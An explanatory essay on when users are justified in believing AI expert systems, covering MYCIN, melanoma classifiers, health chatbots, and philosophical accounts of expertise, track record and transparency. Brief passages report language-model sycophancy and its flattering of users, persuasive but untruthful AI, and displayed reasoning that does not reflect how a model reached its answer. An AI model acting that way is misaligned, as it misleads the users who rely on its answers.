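# When to believe the output of an AI expert system

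## What does a user have to decide, and why is it hard?

An AI expert system is software that gives predictions or recommendations in a field where people normally consult a specialist, such as medicine or tax law. The user may be a layperson with a rash or a professional with a difficult case. Either way, the user must decide whether to believe the system's output, which is a prediction or recommendation about a single case. That decision depends on justification, the philosophical term for what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who concludes from a coin toss that a mole is harmless may be right, but has no good reason to think so.

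### Rules, classifiers and language models

The term "expert system" came into general use around 1975, when it meant a program that reasoned with rules. One well-known example, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford University by Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others to advise doctors on drugs for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the program's two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base held what specialists knew about infections, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B hold, that is evidence for C". The inference engine chained these rules together, usually working backwards from a goal such as identifying the organism. It found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal and prompted the doctor for the data they required. Specialists could read and criticise the rules, and doctors could call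 up the reasoning behind a piece of advice.

MYCIN did well in a test on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, collected prescriptions from MYCIN, Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. Ten cases is very few, though, and the planned trial on hospital wards never took place. The team retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's own retrospective.

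Engineers build a trained classifier from thousands of labelled examples, such as photographs of skin lesions with the correct diagnoses, rather than from written rules. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. No specialist can read through and criticise this very large set of numbers as they could MYCIN's rules. Such programs can perform well. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in which researchers gathered the data from patients as they came to the clinic. On average, the classifiers caught 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists caught 78.6%, and both correctly cleared about 75% of the other lesions. However, the share of melanomas the classifiers caught ranged from 16.4% to 100% across individual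 results.

How a classifier compares with a specialist also depends on the task. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which dermatologists with more than ten years' experience were best at identifying which of nine kinds of lesion a patient had. The AI system PanDerm was best at the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones.

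Language-model advisers are the newest kind and the most widely used. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, and a chatbot built on one will answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose. By late 2026 the strongest models work at or above specialist level in parts of mathematics and programming. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey, 25% of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health said they found the information at least somewhat helpful, but this is weak evidence that it was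 correct, because a wrong answer can seem just as helpful to someone who doesn't know the right one.

### The doctor and the mole

Suppose a family doctor is examining a patient whose mole has darkened over the summer. She sees few melanomas in a year and is unsure whether this is one. She photographs the mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for examining skin, and her software returns "malignant, 80%". She now has to decide what to believe.

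Similar products are on the market. In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested one at two Australian general practices that focus on skin cancer. It scores each photograph from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer counts 0.5 or more as suspicious. DermaSensor, a handheld device for family doctors, analyses how light scatters in the lesion and gives scores up to 10 (Patient Care Online, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised it, but with a warning that doctors should not use it as their only criterion for a diagnosis (The Hospitalist). So the doctor still has to decide how much weight to give the score.

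*Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* (Seger, 2022) describes the relationship between user and system as "epistemically imbalanced". The system can reach conclusions by means that the user could not access, reproduce or, in some cases, even understand. That makes it worth consulting, but it also makes its conclusions hard for the user to check. If the doctor could reliably tell by looking whether the software had classified this mole correctly, she would hardly need the software. Seger points out that a patient listening to a cancer specialist is in much the same position.

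*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways to decide whom to believe. One can assess the issue oneself or assess how reliable the source is. The first is unlikely to work for someone who lacks the expert's training. The doctor can get around this by cutting the mole out and sending it to a pathologist, whose examination Miller and colleagues used as their standard of truth. But a biopsy takes time and leaves a scar, and she wanted the software to help her decide which moles need one. If she biopsies only the moles the software flags, she also learns nothing about the melanomas it misses. So for most outputs, she has to judge how reliable the software is.

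### Believing, estimating and acting

The doctor might respond to "malignant, 80%" in several ways. She might believe the diagnosis and treat the question as closed. She might assign the diagnosis a probability, not necessarily the 80% on the screen. Or she might act on it by referring the patient to a dermatologist, whatever she thinks herself.

These come apart in practice. In a trial of DermaSensor at 22 primary care sites, which Patient Care Online summarises, the share of lesions that proved to be cancer ranged from 6% at a score of 1 to 61% at a score of 10. A doctor who knows those figures and sees a 10 should think cancer more likely than not. She should not regard it as established, since about four in ten such lesions are something else. With a score of 1 she should believe that the patient does not have cancer, and she may still refer, because a missed melanoma is so much worse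 than a wasted appointment. (How probable the bad outcome must be before action makes sense is a separate matter, which depends on the costs of each mistake.)

The *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025) measured this gap between belief and action. In it 108 primary care physicians gave a diagnosis, a management decision and their confidence in that decision, first without the output of an AI skin-cancer device and then with it:

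| | Without output | With output |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed as cancer | 71.1% | 81.7% |
| Cancers referred | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Harmless lesions diagnosed as harmless | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Harmless lesions not referred | 44.2% | 32.4% |
| Physicians highly confident in their decision | 36.8% | 53.4% |

In both conditions the physicians referred more lesions than they judged to be cancer, as one would expect of careful people who know they may be wrong. The device's output led them to catch more cancers but also to refer more harmless lesions. Their confidence also rose, and the increase would have felt the same to them if the device had been poor.

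Laypeople show the same separation, although the evidence is thinner. Among Americans who had recently used AI for health information, Gallup found that 33% trusted it and 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of it. We can't tell from these percentages whether the people who skipped a visit were also the ones who trusted the advice. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. People who skip a visit because of an AI's output rely on it much more heavily than those who follow up, for whom it only had to be good enough to prompt an appointment.

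### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is a claim about what is true ("this mole is malignant"), while a recommendation is about what to do ("remove it") and so also depends on what the user wants to achieve and avoid. A pathologist can show that a prediction was wrong, but it is harder to show that a recommendation was wrong, because two people who agree on all the facts may still want different things.

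MYCIN's makers divide the choice of a drug into four decisions: whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, which organism is causing it, which drugs might work, and which of those is best for this patient. The early decisions are about facts. The last one also involves allergies, side effects and the severity of the illness, and someone has to decide how to trade these off. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how MYCIN does this as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to cover the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible.

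Not every doctor shares that goal. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the physicians who had originally treated the ten patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. Both the physicians and MYCIN covered every treatable organism, but they differed in how much unnecessary medication they prescribed for the sake of safety. The eight evaluators also differed among themselves. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. MYCIN's 65% therefore measures agreement with specialists, not the share of its answers that were true.

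A user can accept a prediction and reject the recommendation that comes with it. A very frail patient might believe that a mole is malignant and still prefer to leave it alone. Predictions and recommendations can also be hard to tell apart. When a manufacturer labels a score of 0.5 "suspicious", it has already decided how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one melanoma, and a doctor who sees only the label adopts that judgment without having considered it.

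### What would justify the belief?

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from reliability, the tendency of a process to give true rather than false results in a stated range of cases. According to externalism, a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable, even if the believer does not know that it is. Internalism requires the believer to have access to what justifies the belief, for instance by having reasons to think the process is reliable.

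Two imaginary doctors show how externalists and internalists differ. The first uses an excellent classifier for moles, which she picked because she liked the colour of the box. The second has carefully read a convincing validation report on her classifier, but the report is forged and the classifier is no good. Externalists will tend to say that only the first doctor's beliefs about moles are justified, and internalists will tend to say that only the second's are. Both views have some merit. The first doctor will usually be right, which is what her patients care about, but she could not defend her trust in the classifier. The second has behaved as a responsible doctor should, but she will keep getting diagnoses wrong.

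Externalism is hard for a user to apply because she cannot tell from an output alone whether its condition is met. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that people who must answer for their decisions cannot take up the external point of view, so they need reasons of their own for thinking the process reliable. Whether the process is actually reliable still matters, because its reliability is what those reasons are supposed to support.

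Schmidt and Blatt add that the belief-forming process includes how the user interprets the output. They imagine a robot whose display shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is a door beyond any reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The software performs identically for both, but one of them may be forming beliefs reliably and the other not.

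The usual explanation for why a user can't simply look inside the system and check its output is that the system is opaque. Schmidt and Blatt quote the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are those that bear on whether the result is right, such as the choice of training photographs. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. MYCIN was opaque to a doctor who had never seen its rules, and became less so as she read them. Because not knowing a single relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, much ordinary laboratory equipment is also opaque to the people who use it. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls the opacity of many modern systems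 essential, since more study would not remove it when the computations are too fast and complex for any human to grasp fully.

An opaque process may still be reliable, and people usually judge whether it is by its track record, meaning its past or tested performance. A record can be too short to support much of an inference, as with MYCIN's ten cases. It can also come from cases unlike the user's. The classifier that Miller and colleagues tested in Australia caught 63.2% of melanomas, whereas American and European studies of the same commercial device had reported between 81.6% and 97.1%. The Australian doctors had submitted only lesions that they already found suspicious, and differences in the numbers of participants make the studies difficult to compare. Still, a family doctor in Queensland who had read only the European results would have expected a much higher detection rate than the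 Australian test found.

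## Can a user judge the system as a layperson judges a human expert?

Patients have long had to decide whether to believe doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, and philosophers have written a good deal about how they might do so. Elizabeth Seger's Cambridge thesis, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, uses the layperson's position as a model for the user's. She asks how someone can gain some justification for believing an AI system's output without becoming an expert in the field.

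One of Seger's examples shows why more explanation may not help. A physician could explain to a cancer patient the reasons for every drug and dose in a treatment plan. But if the reasoning were detailed enough to be strong evidence for the plan, the patient probably wouldn't have the training to recognise it as such. The patient needs some other reason to believe the physician, and the user of an AI system is in the same position. Seger claims only that identifying such a reason for laypeople would put us "at least on our way" to identifying one for users.

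The most influential list of such reasons comes from Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, replying to a fellow philosopher, John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks that someone who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It seems sensible to believe the descriptions, until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Seeing the blindfold gives her a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a justification, even though she has found no mistake in the descriptions.

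Goldman suggests five sources of evidence about experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. His layperson is choosing between two experts who disagree. The family doctor more often has a single program and her own uncertain impression of the mole, but if she had two programs that disagreed, she would be in the position he describes. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls this two-program case the "subject/2-AI" problem.

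### Arguments

An expert's argument can legitimately persuade a layperson in two ways. The layperson may see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is rare, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. Or the layperson may notice how the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and a rival never manages to, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. The philosopher Neil Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled at debate.

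A classifier that returns "malignant, 80%" gives the user no argument to assess, whereas a chatbot will argue at whatever length she wants and answer objections without hesitating. In a person, this would be weak evidence of expertise, because few people can talk fluently about melanoma without having studied it. But a language model's training makes it fluent on nearly every subject, including those on which it is often wrong, so its fluency is much weaker evidence. The user can see this by asking the chatbot to argue the opposite case. If the second argument seems as good to her as the first, the first shouldn't have persuaded her.

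*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and argues that they may not become reliably truthful at the same time. In that case, finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion. Even if the prediction is wrong, users who can't check an argument's premises already face a milder version of this problem.

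Many chatbots also display some step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which looks like the working an expert might show. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Agreement

Goldman shows that whether agreement among several experts is a good reason to believe them depends on how they came to agree. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by polling the followers, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

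He makes the point with probabilities, and it carries over directly to software. Suppose that two programs, X and Y, both flag a mole as malignant. The strength of this evidence is the probability that both would flag the mole if it were malignant, divided by the probability that both would flag it if it were harmless. This ratio can be split into two factors:

[P(X flags it, if malignant) ÷ P(X flags it, if harmless)] × [P(Y flags it, if malignant and X flagged it) ÷ P(Y flags it, if harmless and X flagged it)]

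Suppose X flags 80% of melanomas and 25% of harmless moles, so the first factor is 3.2. If Y is equally good and its errors are independent of X's, the second factor is also 3.2, and the two flags have a combined strength of about 10. If Y is a copy of X under another brand name, the second factor is 1 and the combined strength stays at 3.2. If Y flags 90% of the melanomas X flags and 60% of X's false alarms, the second factor is 1.5 and the combined strength is 4.8.

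Y can be useless as a second opinion without being a perfect copy of X. If Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the second factor is still 1. Y's agreement supports X's answer only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

Human experts are often somewhat independent of each other, because they trained in different places and have seen different patients. This is harder to assume for AI systems. Developers often train their models on overlapping collections of photographs or text, so several models may make the same mistake. Two products may even run on the same underlying model without the user knowing. Three answers from one chatbot to the same question are even less independent, because they all come from the same system.

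Levy objects that a layperson can't tell how independent a group of experts is, or how independent it ought to be, since scientists constantly have to rely on each other's work. But researchers can measure how much two AI systems' mistakes overlap by running both on the same few thousand moles with known diagnoses and counting the mistakes they share. The doctor is unlikely to do this herself, but before she treats a second program as a second opinion, she can ask whether anyone has done it.

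### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. When a medical school gives someone a degree, established experts are certifying that she has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. AI systems have rough equivalents, such as a regulator's authorisation or a pass in a professional examination.

These equivalents are weaker evidence about a system than they would be about a person. Examiners write their questions for human candidates, and a student who can answer them can usually do many things that the examination doesn't test, such as noticing that a photograph is too blurred to use. A program may pass without any of these other abilities. Lack and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of composition", in which users who see a system do well at a narrow task credit it with broader competence.

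Training raises a similar difficulty. Goldman argues that if we have verified that some people are experts, we can infer that the people they train are probably experts too, because they will have learned similar methods. Dermatologists "train" a classifier only in the sense that it learns to match their diagnoses. It may do so using features of the photographs that no dermatologist would use, in which case we can't infer that the classifier is reliable from the dermatologists' expertise.

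On interests and biases, Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If one expert has a financial interest in her answer and her rival doesn't, a layperson with no other evidence should prefer the rival.

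A mole classifier has no career to protect, but its manufacturer has a commercial interest that could influence where it sets the threshold for "suspicious" and which studies it funds. A chatbot's developer benefits when users come back, and users may be more likely to come back if they enjoyed the answers. Bell mentions the sycophancy of language models, their tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as one reason to ask when relying on them is acceptable.

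These interests are obvious to the user, but they don't help much in choosing between products, because nearly every product comes from a company that wants to sell it. They are more useful for choosing between pieces of evidence. The figures from Friedberg and colleagues are a reason to look for at least one test of the software that the manufacturer did not pay for.

### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence, but checking it seems to require answers to the very questions the layperson can't answer. His solution is that a question can be too hard for a layperson at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know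 no astronomy can conclude that she has some special way of knowing.

A pathologist's report can also later confirm or refute the software's assessment of a mole. An AI system is often easier to judge than a person, because researchers can test a classifier on thousands of stored photographs with known diagnoses and publish the results. Few dermatologists would take such a test, and even fewer would show patients their scores. Goldman concedes that laypeople only occasionally know the records of the human experts they have to choose between. A juror, for instance, can't investigate the expert witnesses.

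However, some kinds of success are hard to see. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the mechanic is evidently competent at fitting them, but the customer still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who stays healthy after having a mole removed doesn't know whether it had to be removed.

Levy also remarks that he can easily tell when ChatGPT is breaking down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This test works for breakdowns but is poor at catching errors, since a wrong dose in clear English doesn't look like a malfunction. A user who counts only the failures she notices will therefore think the chatbot more reliable than it is.

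Lack and colleagues compare chatbots with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because she finds out every time whether it was right. Chatbot users could learn in a similar way by checking answers against sources, but they seldom do. Fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check it, according to a figure Lack and colleagues cite.

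### Does using the evidence take expertise?

Levy accepts that all five are marks of a reliable expert, but objects that a layperson who doesn't know whom to trust can't apply them well. She can't tell a good rebuttal from a slick one or judge how much scientists should depend on each other. In a long-running dispute, both sides will have professors, prizes and claims of past success, and each will accuse the other of having been bought.

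Levy compares the layperson who tries to decide anyway with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement on a field outside her own. Trespassing experts are typically unreliable, and there is no reason to expect laypeople to do better. If a layperson knows that she reached her view this way, that knowledge undermines her justification for it. Levy thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works well only for people who started with good sources.

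To judge a system by its published performance data, a user needs expertise in study design rather than in the system's field. A doctor doesn't have to know how to recognise a melanoma to understand that the classifier Miller and colleagues tested in Australia caught 63.2% of them, and the figure doesn't become more convincing when someone presents it eloquently. But the doctor does have to judge the study that produced the figure. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI systems had outperformed clinicians. The review found that only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim. Some comparisons gave the clinicians only the information that the AI system had. A dermatologist who sees only a photograph can't feel the mole or ask whether it has changed.

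That is still an improvement, and Levy's objection seems weaker here than in the disputes that mostly concern him, like the one over climate change, in which capable people work hard to confuse the public. Pathologists do disagree about some borderline moles, but there is usually an accepted way to find out whether a classifier was right, and another team can repeat the test. The family doctor has also read clinical studies before and has some idea which journals and colleagues are careful. If she believes a good independent review of the software, she is building on her trust in sources that deserve it, which Levy allows. A patient who relies on the manufacturer's website may see the same figures without the caveats, and has less reason to believe what he concludes from them.

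The doctor can also collect some evidence herself. She might record the software's output for her next hundred moles, including the ones it clears, and compare it with what a dermatologist later decides. She doesn't need a dermatologist's expertise to do this. She would notice a high rate of false alarms fairly soon, but because she sees so few melanomas, it could take her many years to learn how many the software misses.

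### Can software be an expert or an authority?

A user can weigh all this evidence without deciding what kind of thing the system is. Philosophers disagree about whether software can be an expert. They also disagree about whether it can be an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed than the user to judge a subject that its claims carry special weight.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts. They draw on virtue epistemology, which assesses beliefs by the intellectual abilities of whoever holds them. In their view, expertise requires a kind of understanding and accompanying abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. But a person who uses a system successfully can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. They think questions about trust should concern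 this hybrid. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, the systems themselves, including language models, can hold only a weak authority in certain contexts.

Experts may not have to understand their subject. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, concludes that Ramanujan was an expert who did not understand why his solutions were correct. If so, a lack of understanding doesn't by itself disqualify software from being an expert. But Ramanujan clearly had remarkable abilities of his own, so the example doesn't answer the other part of Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's argument.

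In another of Grundmann's cases, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but a friend who is a world-famous mathematician gives him the answer whenever he asks. Max's mathematical beliefs are nearly always true, but he is not an expert, because he only passes on what he hears. A doctor who only reads her software's output aloud to patients is rather like Max. For the hybrid of doctor and software to be an expert, she presumably has to contribute something, such as knowing when not to rely on the software.

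Hauswald, by contrast, wants to count AI systems as epistemic authorities. As Bell explains his view, the usual definition of an authority presupposes beliefs and testimony, which AI systems probably lack. But people already defer to other things that lack them, so Hauswald revises the definition to include AI systems. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility and nobody can hold them to account. Accountability matters, because a dermatologist who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful. But people are right to believe a good thermometer, though nobody holds it to account. The lack of accountability seems to be a reason to demand more testing, rather than to disbelieve a system that has done well in tests.

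A separate argument holds that a specialist and a classifier may deserve the same blind trust because both are "black boxes" whose reasoning patients and users can't see. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes this analogy. One reason to doubt it is that a patient can ask a specialist whether she has treated a case like this before, and may get an honest "no". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy concerns only whether AI systems can be a source of authority and trust, and was never meant to show that they are experts. They add that a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert, whereas Duede argues that belief in its reliability cannot be reduced to either model.

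The weaker claim that Majszak and Sartori defend is probably enough for someone deciding whether to believe an output. If the software detects 63.2% of melanomas, a doctor has the same reasons to believe "malignant, 80%" whether or not the software deserves to be called an expert. The label may affect what else she expects of the software and what she does with her own opinion, since on some accounts an authority's verdict replaces the listener's reasons instead of adding to them.

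To handle such expectations, Bell proposes that philosophers treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier when this helps to answer a question, while keeping track of where the two differ, as scientists do when they use one system as a model of another. A user could do the same by asking whether each conclusion she would draw about a human expert depends on something the software shares. A dermatologist who is good at spotting melanomas can probably also recognise a fungal infection, because she learned about both in the same training. A classifier trained only to sort moles into benign and malignant may still return a confident score when shown a fungal infection.

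## Is a good track record enough if nobody knows how the system works?

The family doctor can find out how many melanomas her software caught in a trial, but neither she nor its developers can follow the calculation that led it to call this mole malignant. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing the software's track record can make up for not knowing how it reached its answer.

### Computational reliabilism

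The most developed argument that a good track record can be enough is computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a computer's output is justified when the process behind it is reliable, even if that process is opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, such as models of epidemics. They were responding to the sceptical worry that if justification required someone to check every step of a computation, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation, because no human could check them all.

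Durán and Formanek start from process reliabilism, a form of externalism that Goldman set out in 1979. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, which doesn't follow if a bad machine made today's cup by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations, arguing that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation.

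Durán and Formanek also require the doctor to be able to say why she thinks the software is reliable, though she doesn't have to follow its calculation. Externalists like Goldman don't require this, and Durán and Formanek object that externalism therefore makes it hard to explain why scientists test their simulations so carefully. Whatever the doctor cites has to be reliable as well. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start from a random arrangement of households, and a faulty random-number generator would spoil its results however well the rest of the program worked. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

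They describe four sources of reasons to think a simulation is reliable. One of the stronger is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.

In robustness analysis, researchers check whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into connected regions. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were very close, but the regional model put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher because it left out the detailed pattern of contacts. The comparison therefore gives more reason to believe the predicted timing than the predicted size.

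The other two sources are a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the knowledge of experts who choose the assumptions and judge whether the results look plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, except in fields such as climate science, where data are too scarce for thorough validation.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI and say that some of its sources of reliability need adjusting. Validation carries over easily to a skin classifier, since researchers can compare its outputs with pathologists' reports. Verification is harder because nobody has an equation that separates melanomas from harmless moles, so the program has no exact solution to match. Robustness analysis would mean training several networks and checking whether they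 agree, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same photographs.

### The demand for transparency

Many people think a user needs to know more than the system's track record. Durán (2025) describes their position alongside his own in *Beyond transparency*. On the transparency view, someone is justified in believing an output only if she has been shown how the algorithm arrived at it and has reason to think this account is correct. For the mole, the account might show how its size, shape and colour led the algorithm to classify it as malignant.

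Durán and Jongsma object that the explanation usually comes from another algorithm. A program might draw a heat map over the photograph to mark the areas that influenced the classifier. The doctor can't see how that program works either, so she has no more reason to believe the heat map than she had to believe the diagnosis. If she asks for an explanation of the heat map, she will have the same problem with that explanation.

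Reliabilists have a similar problem, however. A validation study depends on statistics, laboratory equipment and people that the doctor hasn't checked, and Durán and Formanek concede that their chain of justification has no clear end. If reliabilists can stop at a well-run trial, their opponents can presumably stop at a well-tested explanation program. But the doctor would then be relying on that program because of its track record, so even someone who insists on transparency has to rely on a track record at some point.

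The two views may also be less opposed than they look. Durán and Jongsma eventually count transparency among the things that contribute to reliability. They call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

### Duede's argument against relying on past accuracy

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past accuracy alone can't justify believing that a deep-learning model is reliable. Deep-learning models, which include most skin classifiers, are neural networks with many layers. Duede first rules out relying on the record of deep learning as a whole, because nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train a model, and one model's failure is little evidence of how another will perform.

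The record of a single model seems more useful. Developers normally keep back some labelled cases during training and test the finished model on them. But they can often produce many models that do equally well on this test and then behave differently in practice, so the score doesn't show how a particular model will behave. Duede adds that in many fields, unusual cases are each rare but common as a group, so even a large test will miss many of them. Researchers can't see what rules an opaque model has learned, so they can't use those rules to work out where it is likely to fail.

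A test can miss many rare kinds of cases. Suppose there are 50 unusual kinds of lesion, and each accounts for one in 2,000 of the lesions a clinic sees. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen lesions has about a 61% chance of including no examples of a given kind, so it will typically miss about 30 of the 50. The model could be wrong about all 30 kinds, which make up about 1.5% of the clinic's future cases, without lowering its test score.

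Even so, if the 1,000 lesions were chosen at random from the clinic's own patients, the test would give a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong overall, without anyone having to understand the model. The sample would include some unusual lesions, on average in the same proportion as among the clinic's patients. But the doctor can't learn from the overall score which lesions the model gets wrong, or how well it will do if the mix of patients changes. Duede's argument is most convincing on these two points.

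Duede next asks whether we could trust a deep-learning model for the same reasons we trust scientific instruments. People have often relied on instruments they didn't understand. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could adequately explain refraction. Duede thinks such trust can be justified because a physical process connects the instrument to the world and works the same way whenever the conditions are right, just as the mercury in a thermometer always expands when it gets warmer. A deep-learning model, by contrast, is a mathematical function, and no law of nature ties its output to the truth about the mole.

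Some instruments, such as simulations, depend on theory instead. Scientists can trust a simulation without checking each step because they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the rules a deep-learning model has learned, and it may not have learned any that a person could state.

Duede argues that the grounds for trusting human experts don't apply to deep-learning models either. A physicist who can't assess a proof himself may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician says she has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. But if a deep-learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can assess them.

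The comparison with instruments may be too strict. People trusted thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, and this must have been largely because the readings were consistent. Tests of a thermometer are easier to generalise from, because the physical process is regular. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees is very unlikely to be wrong at 25, whereas a network may give different answers for two photographs that look the same to a person. But this difference is in how far test results generalise, which researchers can investigate with more tests.

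Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but that the justification is of a new kind. He expects part of it to come from experimenting on the models as scientists experiment on nature.

### Durán's reliability indicators

Durán agrees with Duede that accuracy isn't enough. In *Beyond transparency*, he extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first covers technical performance, including accuracy and how well the system works when conditions change. The second covers the system's connection with established science, such as whether its categories make sense and whether experts in the field helped to build it. The third covers what other people do with its results afterwards, when they debate them, try to replicate them or run clinical trials.

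Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and Durán reports that the network classified about 95% correctly. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks nobody could justifiably believe that a person was a criminal on the basis of the network's classification, because that classification had no connection with anything researchers know about the causes of crime.

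One could reply that the problem was a poor test. The two sets of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to crime, and Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would have held up on a larger and more varied collection. If it had held up everywhere, for years, ignoring the outputs would be strange. On this reading, scientific knowledge matters because we can use it to recognize when a good result is suspicious and needs more testing.

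Such knowledge can also help with Duede's question about where a model will fail. Durán discusses a network, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate, but only because hospitals treated those patients differently. A doctor who knows this can see, without following the network's calculation, that it would be dangerous to send a patient with asthma home because of a low score. But the example also gives some support to transparency, because the researchers noticed the pattern in a simpler model whose rules they could read.

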